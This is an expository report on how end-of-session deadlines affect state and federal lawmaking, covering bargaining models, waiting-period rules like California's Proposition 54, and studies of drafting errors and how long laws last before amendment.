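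Massachusetts legislators ended their formal sessions in 2024 without passing major bills on clean energy, hospital oversight and economic development, after negotiating into the night. These bills might not have failed for lack of time, because two leading legislators preferred no bill to the one on offer. GBH reported that the House Speaker was willing to lose a health care bill rather than accept a weaker one, and that the Senate's lead negotiator on energy preferred to try again the next year.

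It is hard to tell whether a bill died for lack of time or lack of votes, for three reasons. Leaders avoid votes they expect to lose, so a bill without a majority leaves the same record as a bill without a slot on the schedule. Leaders also often choose to leave the bills with the weakest support until last. Finally, opponents can cause the shortage of time by using it up themselves.

Even the date a bill died can be unclear. MultiState notes that most bills stall gradually instead of being formally rejected, and carryover can revive some of them. California's suspense file is an exception, because the appropriations committees hold bills at a hearing on a known day. But the committees can hold a bill for its cost, its politics or both, so a count of held bills doesn't show how many ran out of time.

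### Why late bills differ from early ones

Colorado's schedule leaves many costly bills until the end of the session, and complicated or disputed bills tend to take longer in any legislature. Because of this selection effect, laws passed in the final week might need more correction than earlier ones even if nobody had rushed.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. A legislature passes 400 laws, of which 300 are simple and 100 are complicated. Within three years it has to correct 5% of the simple laws and 20% of the complicated ones, no matter when they passed. It passes 210 simple laws and 30 complicated ones before the final week, then 90 simple and 70 complicated ones during it. It will then correct about 7% of the early laws and 12% of the late ones, only because a larger share of the late laws are complicated.

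There is good evidence that late bills are harder. In the House votes that Ardoin and Newmark studied, 11% of those after midnight were "key votes", the ones *Congressional Quarterly* judged most important, compared with 2% of the rest. Close votes made up 20% of the late group and 6% of the others, and 70% of late votes divided the parties, compared with 54% of the others. Late votes in the Senate were also more often key votes but less often close, though these figures are uncertain because there were only 41 late votes.

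Federal spending bills show the same thing over a longer period. Woon and Anderson (2012), in *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations*, measured how long 423 of these bills took to go from the president's budget proposal to the president's signature, for fiscal years 1977 to 2009. Three-quarters became law after the fiscal year began on October 1, Congress's deadline for finishing them. All the bills were on time in only four of those years, and in nine years none were.

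Woon and Anderson then examined why some bills took longer, using a model that estimates how likely an unfinished bill is to pass at any given moment. After October 1, that likelihood fell by 88% when the ideological distance between a Republican president and Congress grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data. Greater distance between a chamber's majority party and that party's members on its appropriations committee had a similar effect, reducing the likelihood by 63% in the House and 75% in the Senate. Bills with more local projects passed sooner, while disputes over abortion delayed passage.

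They think these delays are partly a choice by negotiators, who risk rejection to get a better deal, like the Senate in the earlier example of hidden information. They also found that spending bills moved faster in election years, when members wanted to be out campaigning, and slowed after the election, which suggests that timing depends on what else members could be doing. But October 1 is a less strict deadline than a state legislature's adjournment, because Congress can pass a temporary spending law and keep negotiating.

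Selection can also work in the other direction. If leaders hold back easy bills until the hard ones have passed, the final week fills with simple, uncontested laws that need little correction, and these can hide any damage that haste does to the rest. The comparison is barely useful in New Mexico, where 93% of measures pass in the last five days, because the late group is the session's normal output and the 27 early measures are the unusual cases.

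The date of the final vote may also be a poor guide to when a bill was written. Keefe and Ogul argued that committees had studied virtually all late bills months earlier, without hurrying, and that only the voting was last-minute. They made an exception for hastily drawn floor amendments, and Illinois Policy complains of a similar practice. Illinois's constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on three separate days, but legislators replace the text of bills that have already had some of their readings, then vote on new text they have barely seen. A count of late passages includes both these hurriedly written bills and the ones committees studied months earlier.

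To separate them, researchers would need to date a bill's text as well as its vote. They could compare successive versions to measure how much of the final wording first appeared in the last week. A bill that passed on the last night with the same wording it had in March belongs with the early bills. Researchers could also compare provisions within a single law to see whether the legislature later had to fix the late additions more often than the older text. That would hold the subject and the sponsor constant, but it wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because the clauses negotiators settle last are often the most disputed.

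Delays unrelated to a bill would better show whether it failed for lack of time or lack of votes. In Missouri, filibusters over landfills and sports betting held up unrelated bills, and New York's late budget left less time for bills on every subject. A researcher could take bills that were ready for a final vote at about the same time and compare those that got one before such a delay with those that had to wait. A researcher could also check what happens to dead bills in the next session. A bill that only ran out of time should pass fairly soon if its sponsor reintroduces it to much the same members, while one that lacked votes will probably stall again.

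## Comparisons of short and long sessions, and of rules that slow bills down

Researchers can also study time pressure by comparing legislatures with long and short sessions. If deadlines shift power or weaken scrutiny, the effects should be larger in New Mexico's 30-day session than in California's eight-month one. The clearest evidence concerns budgets. In *The Roots of Executive Power*, Kousser and Phillips (2007) describe budget talks between a governor and a legislature as a "staring match" won by the side better able to wait.

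### Who can afford to wait for a budget

Their model applies Rubinstein's dollar-splitting game to the governor and the legislature. Each player has a patience level between 0 and 1, which is the share of a payoff's value that survives one more round of delay. A legislature with a patience of 0.8 doesn't care whether it gets 40 cents now or 50 cents a round later. If the legislature's patience is *L*, the governor's is *G*, and the legislature proposes first, then:

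*legislature's share* = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *L* × *G*)

| Legislature's patience (governor's is 0.9) | Its share if it proposes first | Its share if the governor proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53 cents | 47 cents |
| 0.8 | 36 cents | 29 cents |
| 0.5 | 18 cents | 9 cents |

When both players are equally patient, going first is worth about five cents. If the legislature's patience drops from 0.9 to 0.8, it loses at least 17 cents. Both sides still settle immediately, as in Rubinstein's original model, so the model explains who gains from the threat of delay but not why budgets run late.

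Kousser and Phillips expect legislators with short sessions to be less patient than the governor in budget negotiations. Many have other jobs to return to, and failing to agree on a budget usually brings them back for a special session, while the governor is paid to stay all year. An adviser to Oregon's governor John Kitzhaber told Kousser and Phillips that "as session goes on, the wait is in our favor." Neither side can comfortably rely on last year's budget if they fail to agree. In 23 states a late budget shut down the government automatically, and only nine allowed any kind of temporary budget.

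To test this, they compared the change in spending per resident that governors proposed with the change that became law, in 47 states over fiscal years 1989 to 2004. In states with citizen legislatures, which have low pay, few staff and usually short sessions, each extra dollar the governor proposed was associated with 86 more cents in the final budget. The figure was 70 cents for legislatures in the middle group and 46 cents for professional ones. After they controlled for the economy, party strength, and differences between states and years, the figures fell to 79, 55 and 29 cents, but the gap between citizen and professional legislatures grew from 40 to 50 cents.

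Session length seems to account for much of this gap. When Kousser and Phillips tested the parts of professionalism separately, 100 more days in session reduced the governor's influence by roughly ten cents on the dollar. The number of staff made no clear difference, which counts against the common view that professional legislatures resist governors mainly because they have more expertise. Legislators' pay made no clear difference either, though the model predicts that it should, since well-paid members don't need a second job.

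A close match between the proposed and final budgets doesn't prove that the governor out-bargained the legislature. Governors and legislators often work from similar revenue forecasts, and part-time legislators may simply accept the governor's forecast. Conflict could also lengthen sessions, because legislators who reject the governor's budget have to stay and write another. Kousser and Phillips do address another concern, that governors facing a strong legislature might ask for less in the first place. That would make professional legislatures look more compliant than they are, so the measured gap would be smaller than the true one.

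### Why governors do worse on policy bills

A state needs a budget, but it can do without most other bills. Suppose a governor proposes a new office to audit the AI systems that state agencies use. If the legislature ignores the proposal, current law stays in place and nobody has to come back for a special session. Legislators lose little by waiting, so their need to go home gives the governor no leverage. Kousser and Phillips therefore expect the legislature to set the terms on policy bills by offering the governor a version to take or leave.

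They tested this on the main proposals in governors' 1997 State of the State speeches. In the 35 states with usable records, governors made about eight proposals each. On average, legislatures passed two of them largely intact and half of one as a compromise, for a success score of 29.7%. Nevada's governor got six of eight, and George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, got none of six.

The low average fits the theory, but it can't be compared directly with the budget figures, because one counts proposals and the other counts dollars. The details fit less well. Governors did no better against less professional legislatures, as expected, but they also did no better when their own party controlled the legislature, and those with stronger veto powers did worse. With only 33 states in the analysis, few effects would show up clearly. Kousser and Phillips conceded that the findings were "not kind"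 to their account of policy bills. For a later book, Kousser and Phillips (2012) gathered more data and interviewed governors and their staff, and they again concluded that governors have the advantage on budgets and legislators on policy.

These tests cover only what governors asked for. Many AI bills start with a legislator, and a governor who is content with current law can then be the one who loses nothing by waiting. The sponsor needs a deal before adjournment and may have to accept the governor's changes to get it. The theory also implies that attaching an AI measure to the budget shifts bargaining power over it from legislators to governors, especially in states with short sessions.

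### What second chambers do with more time

A short session also leaves each chamber less time to examine the other's bills. In *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, Adam Brown and Alex Garlick (2023) used the records of 186,453 bills from 44 states between 2009 and 2018 to calculate how often one chamber passed the bills it received from the other.

On average, second chambers passed 73% of these bills. The rate was about 11 percentage points lower in states with fairly long sessions (one standard deviation above the mean) than in states with fairly short ones (one standard deviation below). Once the analysis included session length, pay and other spending per legislator made no clear difference. Having different parties in control of the two chambers reduced the rate by five or six points, a smaller and less certain effect than that of session length.

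Brown and Garlick argue that chambers with little time divide the work, with each examining its own members' bills and mostly trusting the other to have done the same. Utah's legislature passed an average of 462 bills in sessions with 33 working days, or 14 a day. Excluding voting time, the median successful bill got about four minutes of floor time in its first chamber and two in its second.

But a second chamber can refuse a bill without examining it. In 2018 the president of the Massachusetts Senate held back a horse-racing bill to retaliate against the House Speaker, who had let a Senate priority stall, and racing in the state became illegal for a time. Brown and Garlick's measure doesn't distinguish bills blocked in retaliation from those that failed on their merits or ran out of time. Amendments might show scrutiny more directly. Brown and Garlick left them out because they couldn't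 separate helpful amendments from hostile ones, but they note that Todd Makse found more second-chamber amendments in professional legislatures, which supports their reading.

California is an exception to this pattern. Its legislature sits for most of the year, yet its second chambers approve an unusually large share of bills, possibly because the appropriations committees remove many bills before the other chamber sees them. At the 2025 suspense hearings for bills still in their first chamber, the Assembly's committee held 35% of 666 measures and the Senate's held 29% of 432, according to *Some 2025 California Legislative Session Tidbits* (Micheli, 2025). Chris Micheli is a Sacramento lobbyist who often writes about the legislature's procedures.

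Legislators who are short of time can also use text that somebody else wrote. Brown and Garlick cite *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), by Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray, for the point that less professional legislatures may partly make up for what they lack by leaving bill-writing to lobbyists and to groups that work in many states. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's 2014 article on business groups' "model bills" also links corporate influence to legislatures' policy capacity, meaning their time, staff and expertise for making policy. Both studies compare legislatures with one another, so they don't show that a legislature copies more in its last week than in its first. A definition that another state has already used for two years may be safer than a new one written in a hurry, unless the copied definition refers to an agency or statute that the new state doesn't have.

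### Rules that make legislators wait

A legislature can't easily lengthen its session, but it can require a pause before a vote. The effect of such a rule depends mainly on who can waive it.

| Rule | Required wait | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| California constitution, older rule | Each chamber reads the bill's title on three days | Two-thirds of the chamber votes to skip it |
| California constitution, Proposition 54 (2016) | The final text is online for 72 hours before the vote | The governor declares an emergency and states in writing that the bill can't wait, and two-thirds of the chamber agrees |
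| Utah Senate rule | Two floor votes at least 24 hours apart | The Senate suspends the rule for a particular bill |
| Illinois constitution | Each chamber reads the bill's title on three different days | No formal exception |
| New York constitution | Members have the final text for three legislative days | The governor sends a "message of necessity" |
| US House rule (2011) | The text is available for three days | A majority votes to waive the rule |

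Utah's senators can suspend their rule themselves, and routinely do. Brown and Garlick found that over ten years, 54% of the bills that passed had received both Senate votes. Senators skipped the extra vote on 58% of House bills and 33% of their own. California's 72-hour rule is much harder to waive, because the constitution limits the exception to disasters and similar dangers. Micheli (2024) points out in *Can Proposition 54 and the 72-house in Print Rule Be Waived?* that by June 2024 the legislature had used the exception on one day, March 16, 2020, for two pandemic spending bills.

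New York's governor has more freedom, because a message of necessity only has to state facts that, in the governor's opinion, require an immediate vote, and the state's courts have declined to judge whether those facts are sufficient. Governor Andrew Cuomo issued messages for the law allowing same-sex marriage in 2011 and for a major gun law in 2013, which the legislature passed within about a day of its introduction. Legislative leaders who settle a bill in the last three days of a session need a message to hold the vote, so the rule gives the governor influence before the signing window opens. Nobody appears to have compared laws passed with a message to laws that waited the full three days.

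Illinois's constitution makes no exceptions to its three-readings requirement, but legislators get around it with shell bills. A member introduces a bill that makes a trivial change in wording, and the first chamber reads it on three days and passes it. The second chamber then replaces the bill's text shortly before its own final vote. The first chamber only has to agree to the new text, even though its three readings covered only the trivial change.

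Illinois courts haven't stopped the practice. The state constitution requires the Speaker and the Senate president to certify that each bill met the procedural requirements. In *Geja's Cafe* (1992), the state supreme court refused to examine whether such a certificate was accurate, although it criticized the legislature's record of policing itself. There seems to be no before-and-after study of the three-readings rule either. The legislature's rush in the last week of May 2026 shows that the rule doesn't prevent a logjam, but it doesn't show how large the logjam would be without the rule.

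Demands for a waiting period in Congress grew after the House passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill by 219 votes to 212 on June 26, 2009. Volokh's *A read-the-bill rule for Congress* describes how leaders replaced the committee's 1,000-page text with a 1,200-page one on Monday evening and added 300 pages of amendments at 3 a.m. on Friday, the day of the vote. No complete copy of the bill existed when members voted. That month, two members proposed that the House post every bill online for 72 hours and require a two-thirds vote to waive the wait, according to the Wilson Center's *Members of Congress Catch 72-Hour Bug From Constituents*. Republicans adopted a three-day rule after they won the House in 2010, but waiving it takes only a simple majority, the same as passing the bill.

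Volokh wanted more than a waiting period. She proposed a norm, not a statutory requirement, that members vote for a bill only after reading the whole text, and otherwise vote no or not vote at all. She also called for bills in plainer language. Jones, another legal scholar, questioned whether members of a modern legislature could feasibly read and understand every bill. Representative John Conyers had similarly said that reading a thousand pages is little use without "two days and two lawyers" to explain them. Congress hasn't adopted the norm, so there are no results to judge it by.

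Before-and-after evidence is scarce partly because legislatures seldom change these rules. In *When Process Becomes Power*, Howard and Provins (2026) compared 28 rules across state chambers with how far each party's members advanced their bills between 1993 and 2017. They treated each chamber's rules as fixed throughout, because changes are rare and often involve several rules at once. They classified required reading days as helping the minority party and the power to override readings as helping the majority.

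In chambers with more rules that favor the minority, majority members had somewhat less success at several stages, including committee and final passage. But that group of rules includes four others besides reading days, such as allowing dissenting committee reports, so the result can't be attributed to reading days. Howard and Provins put deadlines in a separate group of rules that should affect both parties equally. Majority members did slightly better at the later stages in chambers with more of those rules, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance.

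### California's 72-hour rule

Proposition 54 is the best documented of these rules because it is recent and voters imposed it. Supporters said it would give the public time to read bills. Opponents, including the state's Democratic Party and its main labor federation, said the notice would let interest groups break up delicate deals by lobbying, according to CalMatters' *Proposition 54 last minute lawmaking* (2016). The measure also requires the legislature to post videos of its public meetings. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Prop 54* estimated the cost at $1 million to $2 million for equipment and about $1 million a year after that, which is under 1% of the legislature's budget.

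A dispute over the rule's wording began within months. In June 2017 the Assembly passed 95 bills less than 72 hours after amending them. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Sam Blakeslee, a former legislator who had sponsored the measure, accused the Assembly of breaking the law. The Assembly replied that the rule covers only a bill's final passage, not the vote that sends it to the other chamber.

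The text of Proposition 54 gives the Assembly a reasonable case. Micheli's *'Final form' and the 72-hour rule*, in Capitol Weekly, notes that the legislature has no definition of "final form". Two older ballot measures with similar waiting periods apply them to passage "in each house", a phrase Proposition 54 lacks. In CapRadio's *Experts say Prop 54 offered transparency but should apply to more votes* (2017), Mindy Romero of the University of California, Davis, said the gap went against the measure's spirit. The sponsors had months to write the measure, so a law can be ambiguous even when its drafters aren't rushed.

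Fox and Hounds Daily's *What a difference three days makes* reports conflicting views of the rule from people who worked under it at the end of the 2017 session. Senator Jim Beall said it had helped pass a complicated package of housing bills, because sponsors had to explain them earlier and colleagues trusted that nobody would slip in a change. Kevin de León, who led the Senate, blamed the rule for the failure of a bill requiring all the state's electricity to come from clean sources, saying it had reduced his time to negotiate with unions and utilities. The legislature passed that bill the next year, under the same rule. A lobbyist said legislators would no longer change a bill on request in the last hours.

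These are first-year impressions, mostly from people with a stake in the bills. A proper evaluation would require a count of the bills that legislators rewrote in the last three days of each session before 2017, and no such count seems to exist.

### Whether a waiting period only moves the deadline

If negotiators put off agreement until the last possible moment, a 72-hour rule should make them settle 72 hours earlier and change little else. Some clearly do this. *A Look at the 72-Hours in Print Rule in the 2019 Session* (Micheli, 2019) reports that legislators amended 16 bills on the last day the rule allowed. *Chart of 72-Hour Bills in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2024) gives the yearly number from 2018 to 2024, which ranged from 10 to 25 and averaged about 16, with no steady trend. That is a small share of the hundreds of bills the legislature handles at the end of a session.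 Without figures from before 2017, though, it is unclear whether the rule reduced the number of late rewrites or only moved them earlier.

Legislators also start the 72-hour clock sooner by publishing amended text online before they formally adopt the amendment. *How Is a Bill 'In Print' When It Will Be Amended* (Micheli, 2025) traces this practice to Proposition 54. In one of its examples, the Assembly amended a bill on August 29, 2022, but the amended text had been online since the morning of August 27. Readers still get their 72 hours, so the practice weakens the rule less than Illinois's shell bills weaken the three-readings requirement.

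In 2025 and 2026, late deals pushed back the end of the session instead of shortening the waiting period before a vote. In September 2025, the governor and legislative leaders agreed on California's market for greenhouse gas permits early on a Wednesday, too late for a vote by Friday, the scheduled end of the session. Both chambers suspended their joint rule on the closing date and voted on Saturday. Jesse Gabriel, who chaired the Assembly's budget committee, blamed the last-minute rush partly on a redistricting fight that had taken up a week in August. He also called dragging things out to gain leverage "a very clear negotiating strategy", according to LAist's *California lawmakers deliver major Democratic climate, housing and labor wins to Newsom*.

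Micheli expected no extra day in 2026, because in even-numbered years the constitution stops most votes after August 31. But late on August 28, the main bill in the final budget package still wasn't in print, so legislators couldn't vote on it by the deadline. Sisney (2026) explains in *Urgency clauses in budget legislation* that the constitution exempts "urgency" bills from this cutoff, though they generally need two-thirds of each chamber. Leaders added an urgency clause to allow a vote on September 1, Sisney (2026) reports in *Updated end-of-session budget bill information*. Austin (2026) reported in *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms after blocking key parts* that legislators were also due to vote that day on a bill to help wildfire survivors. A disputed AI bill with only a bare majority couldn't use this exception, so in an even-numbered year its sponsor has to finish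 the text by the end of August 28.

The objection is therefore right about bargaining, but once the bargaining stops, the text stays the same for three days and anyone can read it, which the old rules didn't guarantee. Committees don't get the same protection. In 2017 some held night hearings on bills that legislators had rewritten only days before. In 2025 senators on the budget committee complained that they had first seen bills to spend millions of dollars the day before their hearing, when it was too late to amend them.

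The rule could make drafting better or worse. Three days give lawyers, agencies and companies a chance to find a wrong cross-reference or an unworkable definition. But any correction to the text restarts the 72 hours. A sponsor who learns of a mistake on the last day of an even-year session must usually either pass the bill with the mistake and fix it the following year, or lose the bill.

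## Measurements of drafting errors and of how long laws last

If a sponsor passes a bill with a known mistake and fixes it the next year, there is a second law that records the repair. Most mistakes leave less evidence, and researchers have no agreed way to measure drafting quality. They count what is easy to find in official records or in the text of a law, and every count is incomplete.

| Measure | What researchers count | What they miss |
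|---|---|---|
| Corrected prints | Bills or committee reports reissued with a correction | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
| Text complexity | Length of sentences, references to other laws | Short, clear sentences that are wrong |
| Later use | Citations in later laws, inclusion in the legal code | Good laws on narrow subjects |
| Early amendment | Changes in the first months or years | Defects that courts and agencies work around |
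| Repeal | Laws taken off the books | Laws still in force that nobody applies |

Amendments and repeals also reflect policy changes unrelated to drafting. A new majority may repeal a law that has no drafting errors because it dislikes what the law does.

### Corrected reports in the US Senate

When Congress finds a mistake in a printed bill or committee report, it can issue a corrected edition called a star print, after the small black stars on its title page. The new edition replaces the old one, even if only one word has changed. *Legislative Error and the "Politics of Haste"* (Lewallen 2016) uses corrected committee reports to study errors in the US Senate from 1981 to 2012.

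Lewallen linked errors to committees' workload and inexperienced members, to a recent change in the Senate majority, and to one party controlling both chambers. In a 2017 article about the research, Lewallen put the effect of one-party control at about 10% and added that errors rose when funding fell for the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bill text. Congress cut that office's budget by almost 14% in 2013–14 and by another 11% in December 2015, nearly a quarter in all.

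Despite its title, Lewallen's study doesn't measure haste directly, such as by comparing reports written in the last week before a recess with earlier ones. A new majority could make mistakes because it is hurrying to deliver the quick results it promised, or because its committee chairs are new to the job. Workload is the closest of these influences to time pressure, but a busy committee also has more reports in which to make a mistake.

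These star prints also don't measure errors in the law itself, because they correct committee reports, which explain bills to the rest of the chamber. All the corrected reports came from the Senate, which Lewallen found curious. The House surely makes mistakes too, so the count probably depends partly on how each chamber records its corrections. The funding result is indirect, because the Legislative Counsel's lawyers mainly draft bills rather than committee reports. Their budget may be a proxy for how much expert help the Senate had in general.

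The errors that Congress catches tend to be glaring. In 2013 a House member introduced a bill that would have funded the whole federal government with $967 million instead of $967 billion. A 2012 bill was meant to suspend new federal regulations until unemployment fell below 6%, but it referred to the "employment" rate. The House had to correct the error, and the resolution approving the correction contained a typo.

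Subtler mistakes can last for years. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits for health insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State", although the federal government ran the exchanges in many states. Opponents argued that people in those states didn't qualify for the credits. Lewallen quotes a congressional staffer who blamed "the rushed way a law was passed". In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the credits in every state. Because the court resolved the problem without an amendment, a count of amendments would miss this well-known drafting defect.

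### Sentences and cross-references in Italian laws

Computers can score the text of every law a country passes, which gives researchers far more data than star prints do. In *From Weber to Kafka*, Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) scored 75,865 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016, about 100 million words. They took four measures from manuals on drafting laws, covering long sentences, which are harder to follow; gerunds, which in Italian tend to hide who is supposed to do what; preambles, which list earlier laws the reader has to know; and references in the main text to still more laws.

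All four worsened after Italy's stable postwar party system began to break down at the end of the Cold War.

| Measure | Laws before 1987 | Laws from 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in characters | 198 | 240 |
| Gerunds per 1,000 words | 0.48 | 1.90 |
| Share of laws with a preamble | 35% | 67% |
| References to other laws per 1,000 words | 6 | 12 |

Parliament also produced 86% more words of law per quarter. German laws kept citing other laws at a steady rate of about 2.7 references per 1,000 words. Germany was exposed to the same new European rules, so those rules are unlikely to be the main cause of the change in Italy.

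Gratton and colleagues blame the shorter time that Italian politicians could expect to stay in office. In their model, politicians want to look competent, and voters learn that a reform is useless only when the bureaucracy carries it out. An incompetent politician can therefore gain by passing a useless reform that won't be carried out before the term ends. Let *c* be the share of politicians who are competent, *p* the chance that a competent one has a good reform to offer, and *h* the chance that the bureaucracy carries out a reform before the term ends. Then:

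*chance that an incompetent politician passes a useless reform* = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)*h* / [(1 − *c*)(1 − *p* × *h*)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the chance is zero. Suppose *c* and *p* are both a half. If a five-year term gives the bureaucracy a 60% chance of carrying out a reform, an incompetent politician passes a useless reform about 7% of the time. If a two-year term lowers the bureaucracy's chance to 30%, the politician passes a useless reform 32% of the time.

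To test this, Gratton and colleagues compared legislatures that ran their full five years with three that collapsed after two years. Members could often see a collapse coming, because the government had a thin majority or none in the Senate. They also had a reason to hold on until the two-year mark, when they qualified for a pension. Gratton and colleagues measured competence by what members could earn outside politics, after adjusting for age and other characteristics. Relative to their colleagues, less competent members introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws in the short legislatures than in the full ones.

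That test counts bills and laws but does not measure how well members wrote them. A separate comparison found that less competent members' laws were worse on all four text measures, but only the differences in gerunds and in the combined score were clearly distinguishable from chance. On the combined score, their laws were worse by 18% of a standard deviation.

These results imply very little damage to the average law. Suppose less competent members normally pass half of all the laws that members propose. If they then pass 30% more, their share rises to about 57% and the average score falls by roughly 1% of a standard deviation. Most of the large decline in the table must have other causes. Italian governments, for instance, began bundling unrelated matters into one law to avoid losing votes, and the average law grew from under four pages to more than twelve. They also replaced many ordinary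 laws with decrees and delegated legislation, whose share rose from 13% to 51%. Italian decrees usually open with a list of the laws they rest on, so this switch alone might explain much of the rise in preambles.

A short political horizon is also different from a session deadline. A member who expects an election in two years has plenty of time to write a good law but, in this theory, too little reason to. A session deadline can leave a motivated state legislator with only a few hours to write one. Gratton and colleagues didn't compare laws passed in the final weeks of a legislature with earlier ones.

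Measures of a law's text are a rough guide to whether the law works. An AI law that borrows its definitions from an existing privacy statute would score badly because of its many cross-references, but a company might find it easier to apply than a short law with its own vague definitions.

### Too many bills at once

In an end-of-session logjam, the same few lawyers and committee staff also have to check many bills at once. Gratton and colleagues studied the volume of legislation over the whole postwar period and found that the quality of later laws fell by around 5% after a quarter with about 35% more words of law than usual. But their method assumes that a surge can't affect quality in the same quarter, so it can detect slow damage to the legal system but not mistakes in the laws that parliament was rushing through.

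A rule change in the US House of Representatives provides better evidence on volume. Until 1979, at most 25 House members could sign a bill, so members who wanted credit for an idea often introduced near-copies. The House then removed the limit, which the Senate had never had. *Signalling Incentives and the Quality of Legislation* (Giommoni, Morelli and Paserman, 2022) compares the two chambers before and after the change, using 117,456 bills and 5,670 laws from 1973 to 1989. The number of House bills fell sharply. Laws that began in the House became longer, but their words and sentences became shorter on average. Later laws cited them more often, and Congress was more likely to include them in the United States Code, the official collection of permanent federal laws.

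Having fewer bills could have improved laws because members stopped introducing poor ones or because committees had more time to improve each one. Giommoni and colleagues found that the best fifth of laws improved most, while those near the bottom hardly changed. They conclude that committees had been overloaded. If they are right, a legislature that handles hundreds of bills in a week probably revises them less well, even if every bill was a good idea. But the study covers overload across two-year Congresses, so it doesn't show how much harm a single overloaded week does.

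Citations are also an ambiguous measure, because a law that amends an earlier one normally has to cite it. That citation counts in the earlier law's favor in this study, although the amendment would count against the law in a study of durability.

### Two deadlines outside legislatures

Researchers have measured the effects of deadlines more precisely in other parts of government. Most US federal agencies lose any money they haven't committed by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that the technology projects they start that week get substantially lower quality ratings.

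An earlier draft, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), reports ratings for 686 large technology projects worth $130 billion. The ratings combine an assessment by each agency's chief information officer with data on cost and delays. The odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for projects begun in the last week as for other projects. If one in five ordinary projects scored poorly (odds of one to four), between 35% and 58% of last-week projects would.

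The Department of Justice can keep unspent technology money for the next year. Its year-end rush was much smaller, and the quality of its projects didn't fall. This makes it more likely that the deadline was responsible, although the evidence comes from one department with few contracts.

The reason for the drop may not carry over to legislation, though. Agencies hold money back in case they need it, then in late September spend what is left on projects they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. A legislature in its last week is short of time instead. Liebman and Mahoney do mention one mechanism that both could share. When purchases pile up, a fixed number of contract specialists have less time for each contract, and a legislature's bill drafters are in the same position when bills pile up. The ratings don't distinguish badly chosen projects from badly written contracts.

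The Justice Department's exemption resembles the carryover of unfinished bills from the first year of a two-year term to the second. A researcher could check whether laws passed late in the first year need fewer corrections than laws passed late in the second, when unfinished bills expire.

Drug approval is a closer parallel to lawmaking, because officials have to judge a long document by a fixed date. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for deciding most applications on time. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before the deadline turned out to have serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

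The FDA immediately challenged the result. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted missing four or five safety warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later received the most severe type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can make a large difference.

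Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data from more years and again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more safety problems. Drawing on records of the FDA's outside advisory committees, they suggest that the deadline cuts short the last stage of a review, when officials settle a drug's label and how to warn doctors about its risks. This explanation is the part of their argument most relevant to legislation, because legislators also often settle the details after the main terms.

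But the finding may be wrong. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2011 analysis had clear data errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. The purchasing study is therefore stronger evidence that deadlines lower quality, even though drug review looks more like lawmaking.

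### The hazard of amendment

Researchers can measure a law's durability by checking whether the legislature has amended it. Legislatures have had more time to amend laws from 2018 than laws from 2025, so comparing the share amended from each year would be unfair. Researchers therefore estimate a hazard, which is the probability that a legislature amends a law for the first time in a given period, given that it hasn't amended the law before then.

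Suppose a legislature passes 1,000 laws.

| Year after passage | Unamended laws at the start | First amended that year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| 3 | 720 | 36 | 5% |

After three years, 684 laws remain unamended. The hazard in the second year is 20%, which is the 180 laws amended that year divided by the 900 still unamended when it began. A law passed only a year ago counts only in the first year's calculation, so being new doesn't make it look durable.

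Researchers usually report a hazard ratio, which is the hazard for one group of laws divided by the hazard for another. If laws from the final week had a ratio of 1.5 relative to other laws, their hazards over three years would be 15%, 30% and 7.5%, compared with 10%, 20% and 5% for the others. After three years, about 550 of every 1,000 final-week laws would be unamended, compared with 684 of every 1,000 other laws.

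There seems to be no published estimate of that ratio. *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) comes closest. It studies more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. In all four countries, the risk that a law would be amended for the first time was highest in its first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. Earlier studies of the United States found that laws there stay at high risk for about ten years. A researcher who follows a law for only a year or two may therefore miss much of the period when amendment is likely.

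Brenner and Fazekas mainly studied whether laws last longer if the government first publishes an impact assessment, an official study of a proposal's likely costs and benefits. In any given month, parliaments were 32% to 42% less likely to amend a law for the first time if it had an assessment. The difference was greatest after a different party took power, when the risk of amendment rose by about 30% for laws without an assessment but did not rise for laws with one.

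Haste might explain part of this. Governments can skip the assessment for emergency measures, so the laws without one probably include some that ministers wrote in a hurry. Brenner and Fazekas still found a benefit from assessments after controlling for how long each law spent in parliament, but they had no data on how long ministers had worked on a law before introducing it. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

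Laws that spent twice as long in parliament had a 6% or 7% higher risk of amendment, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Critics of haste would expect a lower risk. Longer debate may improve a law, but contested laws also take longer to pass and are more likely to be amended later. Each extra 10,000 words in a law raised the risk of amendment by about 8%.

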